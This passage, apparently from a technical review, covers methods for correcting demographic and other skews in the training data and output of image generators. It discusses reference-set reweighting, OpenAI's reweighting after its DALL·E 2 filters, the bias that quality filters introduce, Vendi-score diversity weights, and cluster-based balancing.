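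The gap was wider for race. On UTKFace, with about 10,000 training faces, 90% of them white, a 10% reference set cut the discrepancy from 0.453 to 0.285 with importance weights and to 0.091 with the LeCam method. On FairFace, where the groups were white and Black and the training set had about 20,000 faces, the figures were 0.434, 0.317 and 0.094. Training on the UTKFace reference set alone gave almost perfect balance, with a discrepancy of 0.010, but much worse pictures.

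The choice of LeCam divergence seems to matter less than the second discriminator. Um and Suh tried four other distances with the 10% CelebA reference set, and the discrepancy ranged from 0.047 to 0.087, compared with 0.104 for importance weighting. The lowest of these, 0.047 ± 0.033 for the Wasserstein distance, is not clearly different from the 0.039 ± 0.013 for LeCam, though LeCam produced the best pictures. This method and that of Kim and colleagues were not tested against each other and use different kinds of generator, so the published numbers don't show which is better.

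A developer who has a trained generator but no access to its training data can neither weight the original images nor compare new ones with them. Teo et al. (2023), in *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*, instead adapt the generator to the small reference set. They report that this is still very effective without the original data.

### Reference sets in recent work

Work on image generators has since moved away from unlabelled reference sets. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) compares its method with thirteen others for diffusion models, none of which uses a mixed, unlabelled reference set. Two do use reference images. One of these, Score Guidance, needs separate examples of each attribute value, such as faces with glasses and faces without, which amounts to labelling them. A version that uses text instead did worse in most of its reported experiments.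 The comparison omits the method of Kim and colleagues, so it is incomplete, but the trend seems clear.

The likely reason is that the methods of Choi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both act during training, and retraining a large text-to-image model is expensive. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists correction with a balanced reference set among the methods that require retraining, and proposes a method that needs neither retraining nor a reference set. Most recent methods in the comparison by d'Audiffret and colleagues also steer a model that has already been trained.

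Researchers still use density ratios and are working to estimate them better, as in *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025). *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) combines an estimated ratio with a corrected training target, much as Kim and colleagues do, but it addresses misleading correlations between labels and images and does not use a balanced reference set.

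The recent method most similar to Choi and colleagues' comes from physics simulation. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) trains a small classifier to distinguish uniformly drawn simulation settings from those already in the dataset, then uses the resulting ratio to weight a diffusion model's loss. Because the reference distribution is uniform, a computer can draw as many reference samples as the classifier needs. Reference photographs of people are in limited supply unless the developer's own filter caused the skew. In that case, the unfiltered images can serve as a large reference set, as OpenAI has done.

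## Undoing the skew that data filters add

Developers seldom train on everything they collect. They first use classifiers to discard images that look violent, sexual, ugly or badly captioned, and these filters can remove some groups more often than others. Developers who filter their own data still have the original collection, so they can measure the added skew and try to reverse it. They aim only to restore the mix that existed before filtering, so nobody has to decide which proportions would be fair, but any skew already in the original collection remains.

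### What the filters for DALL·E 2 removed

OpenAI described such a correction in 2022 for DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training, OpenAI removed images of graphic violence and sexual content. It trained classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, then had people label more of the images that were hard for the classifiers. It set the thresholds to catch nearly every bad image, even though this also removed many harmless ones, because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

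To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generated less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it generated almost only men, while the unfiltered model generated more men than women.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter removes more images of women, and the classifiers may have been biased.

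Because the filters used only the images, OpenAI could check for skew in the captions. It counted a few hand-picked words in all captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14%, while that of "man" fell by only 6%.

These losses look too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If a collection mentioned women and men equally often, cuts of 14% and 6% would leave women with about 48% of the mentions. Guidance may have magnified the difference, or the filters may have removed professional portraits of women at a higher rate than pictures of women in general. OpenAI published no counts for this prompt, so the size of the change is unclear.

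### Weights from a deliberately weak classifier

OpenAI illustrates its remedy with a dataset split evenly between photographs of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photographs show cats. Doubling the training loss of every dog photograph restores the even split.

To get such weights without naming any categories, OpenAI adapted the method of Choi and colleagues, with the unfiltered data as the reference set and the filtered data as the skewed collection. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from each and weighted each image by the classifier's odds that it came from the unfiltered data. An image with a predicted probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the example, a classifier that recognises only the animal would output 0.6 for dogs and 0.43 for cats, which gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75, so dogs again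 count twice as much as cats.

The reference set is now enormous, which removes the shortage that made the estimated weights collapse in the previous section. However, the exact density ratio cannot correct the skew. Suppose a filter keeps 250 of 500 cats and 125 of 500 dogs. Each surviving photograph makes up 1/1000 of the unfiltered set and 1/375 of the filtered one, so its true ratio is 0.375, whether it shows a cat or a dog. A classifier powerful enough to learn the filter's rule would give every surviving image that same weight, and the skew would remain.

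OpenAI therefore kept the classifier weak on purpose. It used a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained on top of a network whose own parameters stay fixed. The fixed network was a small version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a fitting description get similar embeddings. The probe was meant to pick up broad categories that the filters had thinned out, while staying unsure whether the filters would remove any particular image. If it sees only the category, the weight becomes

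$$w_g = \frac{k}{k_g},$$

where $k$ is the share of all images that survive the filters and $k_g$ the share that survives in category $g$. With about 95% surviving overall, a weight of 4 would belong to a category that had lost roughly three quarters of its images.

How weak to make the probe is a matter of judgement, because the categories it finds may not be groups of people. Suppose it detects beach scenes, which a filter for sexual content probably removes more often than office scenes. Reweighting then gives more weight to beach photographs of women, but not to office ones. The overall number of women may recover while women remain too rare among executives.

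Reweighting could also undo some of the filtering. The surviving images that most resemble the removed ones get the largest weights, and they are likely to include bad images that the filter missed. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *No Safe Dose* by training one text-to-image model on several versions of a dataset of about 8 million images. Repeating the same 96,000 unsafe images until they made up 5% of the data instead of 1.2% raised the unsafe share of the output from 20.6% to 25.5%. Nine in ten of the test prompts were designed to provoke unsafe pictures. Since a higher weight acts like extra copies, a developer who reweights after a safety filter should test safety again. OpenAI's post reports no such test of the reweighted model.

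### How far the 2022 evidence reaches

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. On the biased examples found earlier, its behaviour came much closer to that of the unfiltered model. OpenAI also repeated the caption count, with each word now counting as much as the weight of its image. The frequency of "woman" was 1% below its level in the unfiltered data and that of "man" 1% above. (OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the opposite order to its figures, but the earlier losses of 14% and 6% settle which is which, and The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in this order too.)

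The caption count is the stronger evidence because it covers the whole dataset. The weights also came from images alone, so the method did not guarantee that word frequencies would move back toward their levels before filtering. However, OpenAI chose the words by hand and reports an improvement for most but not all of them. Captions are also only a rough guide to who is in a picture. Most importantly, the count describes the weighted training data, not the images a model generates after training on it.

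There is much less evidence about the generated images. OpenAI rechecked prompts where it had already seen a problem, and its post doesn't give the number of prompts or the share of women before and after reweighting. When prompts are chosen because two models differed on them, the difference will probably shrink a little after any retraining, so a fresh set of prompts would have been a better test. The post also doesn't include a measure of image quality for the reweighted model.

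Even a complete correction would only have matched the unfiltered model, which already drew more men than women as chief executives. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling bias in the original data a difficult sociotechnical problem beyond the scope of the post. The remaining skew evidently mattered to users. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a later technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". It changes the system around the model, not the training data. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with this technique.

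### Filtering less for DALL·E 3

A filter that removes fewer harmless images leaves less skew to correct. For DALL·E 3, the next model, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the change was meant to enlarge the training set and reduce bias against generating women, who were over-represented among the images that the sexual-content filter removed.

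The card gives no figures for the change. It does report that an early version, in a trial with selected users, drew people who were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people when it rewrites users' prompts for the image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) later found the opposite gender skew when it compared DALL·E 3 with its successor on prompts such as "a doctor". Of the individuals that DALL·E 3 drew, 86% were men. The trial users wrote their own prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither test isolates the filters, so the effect of relaxing them on the pictures is unknown.

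Relaxing a filter can make a generator less safe if it lets more unsafe images through. In an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, a model trained on data with no flagged images produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time on their test prompts, compared with 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe. For harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% either way. Narrower filters avoid this problem if they still catch the worst images, and according to OpenAI's own figures, many harmless images had been removed and could be recovered.

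### Filters for quality skew the data too

Most images that developers discard fail a quality test. One common test, which again uses CLIP, compares the embedding of an image with that of its caption and discards the pair if the two are not similar enough. LAION-5B's developers filtered their data this way. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited the same step in DataComp, an academic benchmark for building image–text datasets. They applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest similarity.

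The data had no group labels, so Hong and colleagues inferred the groups with Amazon's face-analysis software, which found about 11,000 images with exactly one face in a random sample of 100,000. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so men's share of these faces rose from about 59% to 62%.

As a second method, they matched each face to the most similar faces in a database of people who had stated their own gender and race. The table combines some of those results with pass rates by caption.

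| Kind of image–text pair | Share that passed the filter |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Face matched to men | 28% |
| Face matched to women | 25% |
| Face matched to Black men | 35% |
| Face matched to Black women | 29% |
| Caption in English | 48% |
| Caption containing "woman" or "women" | 61% |

The filter's effect on gender depended on age. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls were more common than boys and passed more often, while older women passed less often than older men. Captions that mention LGBTQ+ identities failed much more often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed more often than those in any other common language. They made up 35.5% of the raw data and, at these pass rates, would make up about 57% of the filtered data. Websites from non-Western countries also lost more of their images, though the gap narrowed when Hong and colleagues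 looked only at English captions.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for the general pattern in which groups that are already rare lose a larger share of their data. The pattern fits gender, age and language, but it fits race poorly. Faces matched to white people made up 66.8% of the total, yet they passed the filter less often than faces matched to Latino or Black people. Faces matched to Asian people passed least often. The race matching was also less reliable for some groups, and was only 65% accurate for Latina women in a test on held-out faces.

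Hong and colleagues don't claim that the filter rejects images because of who is in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, and those images and captions would pass any reasonable test of whether the text fits the image. The cause matters little to someone training on the filtered data, because the mix of groups has changed either way.

OpenAI's method should be able to reverse part of this skew, because the unfiltered DataComp pool is public. A mild correction, weighting women about 15% more than men, would restore the original gender mix among single faces, but men would still make up 59% of them. A probe that uses only images could not restore the lost languages, except where images differ between languages.

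Filters for beauty can skew a dataset in another direction. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) studies the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image is. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with this model. Among about 1.2 billion images with a score of at least 4.5, those whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. Of the images that reached 6.5, 15,706 had captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and none with "non-binary".

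A safety filter can remove images of women while an aesthetic filter favours them, so a developer who uses both can't infer the net effect from either one. Comparing the data before and after all the filters measures their combined effect, but it doesn't separate a filter's unwanted side effects from its intended ones. If blurred photographs make up much of what a quality filter removes, weights based on this comparison will favour the blurriest photographs that remain.

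### What developers have disclosed since 2025

Filters like these remain in use. The image model HiDream-I1 relied on two LAION models, a classifier for unsafe images and a model that scores aesthetics (*HiDream-I1*, 2025). The open dataset *MONET* (2026) drops an image if any of several safety classifiers flags it, and so accepts some false positives, as OpenAI did in 2022.

OpenAI has disclosed less over time. In the 2025 addendum, it published the gender, race and skin tone of the people its models drew. Men made up 79% of the people the new model drew, down from 86% for DALL·E 3, and white people 67%, down from 90%. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to post-training, the training that follows the main run, and wrote that the data did not imply a single "correct" balance. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has no section on training data or demographic bias. The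 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, mentions "rigorous filtering" of the training data but not reweighting or the mix of people. OpenAI may still correct for its filters without disclosing it.

Other developers do describe rebalancing, but mostly by subject matter. *Goku* (2025), a model for images and video, sorts its training videos into categories, removes some from the common ones and adds repeated or artificial material to the rare ones, with an emphasis on content that shows people. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) keeps every image in categories with fewer than 100,000 and samples from the larger ones. It also draws 20 to 50% more from categories where the model tested poorly. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a scheme that, after filtering, gives each image up to 15 tags from a set of more than 280,000. It then roughly balances the number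 of images across 15 broad categories, and then within each category. *WeLM-Image* (2026) gives each concept a quota of images, so a concept's frequency on the web no longer determines how often the model sees it.

Only *LongCat-Next* (2026) links its rebalancing to damage from a filter. It warns that strict aesthetic filtering can narrow a model towards a uniform "AI-style" look. To counter this, it groups similar images into clusters and samples the sparse clusters more often. Its examples of sparse clusters are rare plants and specialised scientific instruments.

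Balancing a dataset by concept doesn't necessarily balance the groups of people in it. A quota of 10,000 images for "doctor" sets how many pictures of doctors the model trains on, but if 80% of the available pictures show men, the quota will probably include about 8,000 pictures of men. Unlike OpenAI's 2022 method, these schemes aim to make rare things more common than they were in the unfiltered data, on the assumption that rarity itself needs correcting.

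## Raising the weight of whatever is rare

Balancing images by subject still requires someone to list the subjects. A more general approach compares the images with one another and gives more weight to those that resemble few others. It needs no categories, no reference set and no earlier version of the data.

The main argument for this approach is that nobody can list in advance every attribute that will matter. Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Generative Modeling*, give the example of a soap dispenser whose designers had not imagined that it might fail on black skin. Besides ethnicity and gender, they mention body mass index, social origin and camera quality. A reference set covers such attributes only if its collector happened to sample them well.

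A second argument, made by Berns, Colton and Guckelsberger (2023) in *Towards Mode Balancing of Generative Models via Diversity Weights*, is that a dataset should not be treated as "ground truth", because any collection is a limited sample of a complex world. In their view, the images show what typical examples look like, but a generator need not copy their proportions. Ordinary training aims at mode coverage, producing every type of image about as often as it occurs in the data. They propose mode balancing, in which the generator produces every type equally often. They mainly had in mind artists and designers who want varied output, though they also connect the idea to groups that datasets under-represent.

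The choice of similarity measure is still a choice of target, because it determines which images count as rare. If an embedding places photographs close together because their backgrounds match, this approach will raise the weight of photographs with unusual backgrounds, regardless of who is in them.

### The effective number of different images

To maximise variety, a developer first has to measure it. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapts a measure from ecology that defines a habitat's diversity as the exponential of the entropy of its species' shares. A habitat with ten equally common species scores 10, and the score falls towards 1 as one species takes over.

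Images do not come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from a similarity between each pair, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common. For $n$ images these numbers form a matrix $K$. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares, and the Vendi Score is

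$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Berns and colleagues illustrate it with four items, three identical and one completely different. The matrix $K/4$ then has two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.755. The collection contains two kinds of item, but the imbalance makes it slightly less diverse than if both were equally common.

Now let each item have a probability $p_i$ instead of the equal share $1/n$. The eigenvalues then come from the matrix with entries $\sqrt{p_i}\,K_{ij}\sqrt{p_j}$. If the odd item has a probability of 0.5 and each of the three copies has one sixth, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score reaches 2, its maximum for these items. This requires no information about how many kinds there are or which item belongs to which. The copies share the weight that a single item would have had, so the weighting also corrects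 for duplicates.

The collection of 900 A and 100 B images behaves the same way if we assume that images within a group are identical and that the groups have nothing in common. Its score is 1.38, and weighting each A image by 5/9 and each B image by 5 raises it to 2.

Real images are neither identical nor completely different, so the score depends on the similarity function, which the user chooses. The usual choice is the inner product of two embeddings, which also makes the computation feasible because the work grows in proportion to the number of images rather than its cube. The score does not measure quality, and a set of badly garbled images could score highly, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a quality measure.

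### Weights that maximise variety

Berns and colleagues turn the score into a training method by searching for the probabilities that maximise it, which they call diversity weights. The search starts from equal weights and follows the gradient, keeping the weights positive and their sum equal to 1. The generator then trains as usual, except that each training image enters a batch with its own probability.

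Maximising the score alone gives a few images very large weights and others almost none, and a generator that meets the same few images again and again will overfit to them. Berns and colleagues therefore add a second term, the entropy of the probabilities themselves, which is highest when all images count equally. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\gamma\,\mathrm{VS}(K,p) - (1-\gamma)\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

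The published formula has $\gamma - 1$ in the second term, which would push the weights apart, but the accompanying text makes clear that the entropy should rise. At $\gamma = 1$ only variety counts, and lower values keep the weights closer to uniform. Berns and colleagues chose 0.8, where the weights were stable and the score was still near its maximum.

What would these weights do to groups of people? One of Friedman and Dieng's theorems allows a partial answer. If a collection consists of groups that have nothing in common, its score depends only on the groups' shares $p_g$ and on each group's own score $V_g$:

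$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\big(H(p)\big)\prod_g V_g^{\,p_g}.$$

Taking logarithms and maximising over the shares gives $p_g = V_g / \sum_h V_h$. Each group's share is proportional to its own variety, so the shares are equal only if the groups are equally varied. If group A contained 30 effectively different images and group B contained 10, diversity weights would raise B from 10% to only 25%. For faces the rule is only a guide, because men's and women's faces have much in common in most embeddings.

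The published tests used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Berns and colleagues chose digits because they are easy to judge by eye. They avoided faces, which are more relevant to diversity, because they considered them a highly complex and potentially emotive subject. For each of three pairs of digits, they drew five datasets of 6,000 images. They embedded the images with CLIP, optimised the weights for 100 steps and trained a small GAN on each dataset. The table shows how the weights changed the score of the training data.

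| Weights | Zeros and ones | Threes and eights | Fours and nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.77 | 1.96 | 2.07 |
| $\gamma = 0.6$ | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 2.79 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| $\gamma = 1.0$ | 3.08 | 3.67 | 3.60 |

The generators' output reflected the reweighted data, scoring higher the more the weights favoured variety. Precision (the share of generated images that lie close to real ones) and recall (the share of real images that lie close to generated ones) both fell. The ordinary FID also got worse, but FID measured against the reweighted data was at least as good as the standard GAN's.

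However, every dataset had 3,000 images of each digit, so there was no class imbalance to correct. The weights instead favoured unusual handwriting: very thin or thick lines, lopsided zeros, and ones with a nose and a foot. Round zeros and plain straight ones received the lowest weights. The measure also does not seem to have been counting digits, since zeros and ones, the easiest pair to tell apart, had the lowest equal-weight score of the three pairs. The study therefore shows that the weights increase variety as CLIP measures it, but not whether they would correct a 90/10 split. Berns and colleagues write that tests on images of people are still needed, and acknowledge that their method deliberately introduces a bias of its own.

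Batch size is a practical obstacle. Berns and colleagues used batches of 6,000 images, as large as the whole dataset, because in smaller batches the highest-weighted images would dominate and the GAN would collapse to a few outputs. The dataset for a large text-to-image model is too big to fit in one batch. The entropy term helps, and so would a cap on the weights.

The weights can now be computed for large collections. In *The Vendiscope*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2025) maximise the same weighted score with a method whose computation grows linearly with the size of the collection. They analysed nearly 250 million protein sequences in under two hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Most of the sequences with the highest weights were either not yet characterised by biologists or biologically unrealistic. Photograph collections presumably contain equivalents, such as corrupted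 files and odd crops. The protein results also don't establish whether rare images tend to show under-represented groups.

Pasarkar and Dieng also studied 13 image generators trained on CIFAR-10. The generators that made the most convincing pictures tended to memorise the training images with the lowest weights, which add least to the variety of the dataset. Giving these images less weight in training might therefore reduce copying, but Pasarkar and Dieng did not train a generator with their weights.

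*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, a 2026 paper on the Vendi Score, speeds up direct maximisation of the score by a factor of about 35,000 on average, which makes it possible to test the score as a guide to the value of data. Earlier evidence that high-scoring subsets make better training data may have missed the extremes, because nobody had chosen those subsets by maximising the score. Using subsets that cover the range of scores, the paper finds that two of the same size can differ widely in score and in test performance, even when both contain equal numbers from every class. Balancing known classes therefore leaves a good deal of variation in the data untouched.

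### Rare in the data or missing from the output

An image can be rare because its type makes up a small part of the training data, or because the generator produces its type less often than it appears in that data. Diversity weights address only the first, since they are computed before training starts. Several other methods address the second, but they still aim to match the proportions of the training data.

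A GAN's discriminator directly measures under-production. Its odds, $D(x)/(1-D(x))$, estimate the density ratio between real and generated images, just as the odds of Choi and colleagues' classifier did for two collections. For the generator described earlier, which draws group B only 5% of the time although B makes up 10% of the data, the logarithm of this ratio is about 0.69 for a B image and −0.05 for an A image. Both values are 0 once the generator draws B 10% of the time, even though B is still just as rare in the data.

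In *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) record this number for every training image throughout training, because a single reading is unstable. One of their two statistics, the mean over many readings, is high for images that the generator persistently under-produces. In a test on points from 25 separate clusters, the clusters with high means were missing from the output.

The other statistic is the variance, which indicates rarity in the data. They explain this by treating the last layer of the discriminator as a logistic regression on the image's features. The training images determine the regression's weights poorly along directions that few images share, so the output for an image with rare features varies more from one reading to the next. In a dataset of coloured digits, 90% red and 10% green, the average variance was 0.077 for red digits and 0.186 for green ones.

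The method combines the two into one score for each image,

$$s(x) = \text{mean}(x) + k\sqrt{\text{variance}(x)},$$

with a floor of 0.01 and a cap that keeps the highest score within 50 times the lowest. Training runs normally for about 80% of its length. In the rest, each image enters the batches with a probability proportional to its score.

This resampling distorts the target, so a generator trained on it would no longer match the original data. Lee and colleagues remove the distortion at the end. A second discriminator, trained on the data in its original proportions, estimates the density ratio for each generated image, and a filter rejects images of over-produced types more often. The method therefore aims to reproduce the mix of the training data, as Berns and colleagues point out when they distinguish their own method from it. In the 900/100 example, the best possible outcome is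 10% B.

Lee and colleagues looked at seven attributes that are rare in CelebA. The table gives each attribute's share of the data and the average score of images that have it divided by the average score of those that don't. This ratio indicates how strongly the method favoured images with the attribute.

| Attribute | Share of CelebA | Ordinary GAN | Self-Diagnosing GAN | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
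| Wearing a hat | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.69 |
| Bald | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.32 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.27 |
| Moustache | 4.2% | 0.16% | 0.23% | 1.22 |
| Double chin | 4.7% | 0.44% | 0.52% | 1.14 |
| Grey hair | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.10 |
| Pale skin | 4.3% | 0.35% | 0.45% | 1.00 |

Every share rose, but by different amounts. Hats closed about half of their gap and eyeglasses about a quarter, while the others closed 10% or less. Images with pale skin had practically the same score as the rest, so the method did not single them out, and the small rise in their share probably has another cause. The measured shares are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues counted attributes with classifiers that were more than 95% accurate, but a classifier that never labelled an image "bald" would be right about 98% of the time. The comparison between the two generators is more reliable than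 either column alone.

The gains in overall quality were clearer. On CIFAR-10, the FID of one GAN fell from 26.9 to 19.7, with the final filter alone accounting for only about 2.4 points of the drop. For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, it fell from 14.1 to 11.9. Recall rose on both face datasets, while precision fell slightly. In the most extreme test, where 99% of the digits were red, this method was the only one of six whose generator learned to draw green digits.

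A generator that takes a label as input can be skewed differently for different labels. Given the label "blond", a GAN trained on CelebA generates mostly women. In *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) look for the under-produced images with an ordinary classifier that predicts hair colour. The classifier tends to get blond men wrong because they are rare. The 20th-percentile classification loss among blond men was at about the 70th percentile among all blond people. The pattern was similar for eyeglasses, which also correlate with hair colour, but absent for smiling, which doesn't.

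The unsupervised version of Nam and colleagues' method adds a small term that rewards the generator for producing images the classifier gets wrong. It then applies the same kind of filter as Lee and colleagues use to return the output to the proportions of the data. Nam and colleagues report better image quality and more frequent minority attributes than earlier methods achieved on three datasets, including CelebA. Their method needs labels or a reference set to aim for a fair mix.

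### Coverage without a change of shares

Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive GAN*, go after under-production without computing weights. In a GAN, every generated image has to resemble some real image, but nothing guarantees that every real image has a generated counterpart. A generator can therefore ignore a small group at little cost. Yu and colleagues add a loss that works in the other direction. For each real image $x$ it finds the closest of $m$ generated images and pulls that one closer:

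$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{i \le m} \lVert F(G(z_i)) - F(x)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $F$ is a network that extracts features, so the distance reflects content and not single pixels. The pool holds ten generated candidates per real image, and the matching is repeated every 20 passes through the data.

Yu and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on 30,000 CelebA faces with and without this loss. With it, recall rose from 0.73 to 0.85 and precision from 0.86 to 0.93, but FID worsened from 9.4 to 11.6. Recall improved more for rare attributes, rising from 0.46 to 0.67 for bald people, who appear in about 2% of the images, and from 0.58 to 0.74 for people with eyeglasses. They also found that StyleGAN2 covered an attribute less well the rarer it was and the more its images varied. The two factors combined had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the coverage error.

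Recall measures whether real images of bald people have generated counterparts, and a generator can score well on it while rarely generating bald people. Every real image counts once in the matching loss, so 100 B images out of 1,000 still make up a tenth of it. The method keeps a small group from disappearing but doesn't increase its share. A variant by Yu and colleagues matches only images of a chosen group and raises recall for bald people to 0.84, but it needs attribute labels and someone to choose the group.

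Zameshina and colleagues leave the generator as it is and filter its output. They divide images into strata, which are bins defined by automatically computed features, and compare the share $p_i$ of each stratum in the original data with its share $p'_i$ in the output. The filter then keeps a generated image from stratum $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i/p'_i}{\max_j\,(p_j/p'_j)}.$$

If B is 10% of the data but 5% of the output, and the strata happen to be A and B, the filter keeps every B image and about 47% of the A images. The filtered set is 10% B, but the filter discards half of the generated images.

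When the strata are unrelated to the groups, filtering lowers a group's share only if its images fall mainly into strata that the generator over-produces. Zameshina and colleagues consider this unlikely, since generators usually under-produce rare groups. They tested it on faces from GANs, most of them tuned for picture quality. Such tuning can remove groups altogether. In one case, it raised the share of white faces from 72% to 81% and lowered the share of Black faces from 5% to zero.

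The paper's measure, the diversity loss, is 1 minus the lowest ratio of a group's actual share to its target share, so 0 is perfect and 1 means a group is missing entirely. For four ethnic groups it averaged 0.431 over 18 comparisons. With strata built from the last layer of an emotion-recognition network, the best of 19 settings reduced it to 0.395. Three settings made it slightly worse, so the paper's conclusion that reweighting never degrades performance is a little too strong. With strata built from the outputs of an ethnicity classifier, only about 28% of the loss remained on average. But such a classifier must be trained on labelled faces, so the larger gain still depends on ethnicity labels.

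### Balancing clusters of similar images

Clustering is the simplest way to use similarity on a large collection. A developer embeds all the images, divides them into $C$ clusters, and then draws equally often from every cluster. A common choice of algorithm is k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of $C$ centres. Each draw selects a given image from a cluster of size $n_c$ with probability $1/(C\,n_c)$. The developer can instead delete images from the largest clusters until they no longer dominate, which is simpler but discards data.

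If $b_c$ is the proportion of cluster $c$ that belongs to group B, the group's share changes as follows:

$$\text{before: } \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,b_c, \qquad \text{after: } \frac{1}{C}\sum_c b_c.$$

So B gains only if its members are concentrated in small clusters. In the 900/100 example, B rises to 50% if each group forms one cluster, but only to 20% if k-means splits A into four clusters and leaves B in one. If k-means instead separates indoor from outdoor pictures, and B makes up a tenth of both, B stays at 10%. As with diversity weights, a group's new share depends on how much of the variety in the embedding belongs to it.

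*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) applies this to training data for a model that links images and text. Earlier curation pipelines balanced such data by matching captions against a list of queries from a dictionary and Wikipedia. But captions don't describe everything in their pictures, so the visual content can stay uneven. The paper therefore balances the captions by query and the images by cluster, reducing the large clusters.

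Clusters can also help a generator without changing any proportions. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) groups the training images by features from the GAN's own discriminator and gives the generator the cluster number as an input. The discriminator compares the images generated for each cluster only with real images from that cluster, so the generator can't skip a cluster. The method repeats the clustering as the features improve. Training again aims to reproduce the original mix, because it draws each cluster in proportion to its size.

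With 100 clusters, the FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 28.1 to 18.0, better than the 23.6 of a GAN given the true class labels. The mismatch between the classes in the output and in the data also fell by 90%. Random cluster labels gave no improvement, at 29.0. Ten clusters did worse than none, and 1,000 did somewhat worse than 100. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so this test provides little evidence about small groups. A developer could also balance the clusters in the output without changing the data by giving the trained generator each cluster number equally often.

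### Clusters and rarity in diffusion training

Developers of large diffusion models have adopted clustering more readily than diversity weights. ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes balancing images by hierarchical clustering, in which large clusters contain smaller ones, and balancing captions by a measure that scores a word highly if it is frequent in one caption but rare across the collection. A search system that embeds images and text together then finds more examples of particular concepts. The report presents this as a way to balance visual patterns and rare descriptions, but its account of the data does not mention groups of people, and it gives no separate result for the sampling scheme.

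The successor, *Seedream 4.0* (2025), reports that relying only on this kind of top-down resampling favoured natural images over material such as instructional diagrams and formulae. ByteDance therefore built a separate pipeline for that material. This required naming the neglected category, which balancing by similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

Other developers combine automatic grouping with explicit categories from the start. *WeLM-Image* clusters about 600 million images by appearance and also sets concept quotas. It evaluates the model during training and adjusts the sampling where the model is weak. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) uses a trained classifier to sort images into 10,000 fine-grained categories, on the reasoning that coarse categories let common subjects crowd out rare ones. It then samples by category and by aesthetic score. Sampling by aesthetic score could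 bring back a skew that sampling by category removes, given what Taylor and colleagues found about aesthetic scores and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

*BlendFusion* (2026), which produces training images for diffusion models by rendering computer-made scenes, selects for variety more aggressively. It embeds the images and uses farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already selected. This method does not account for how common a type of image is, so a thousand near-identical views count for about as much as one. That suits rendered scenes, which have many redundant views, but on photographs from the web it would pick the oddest images first, including broken ones.

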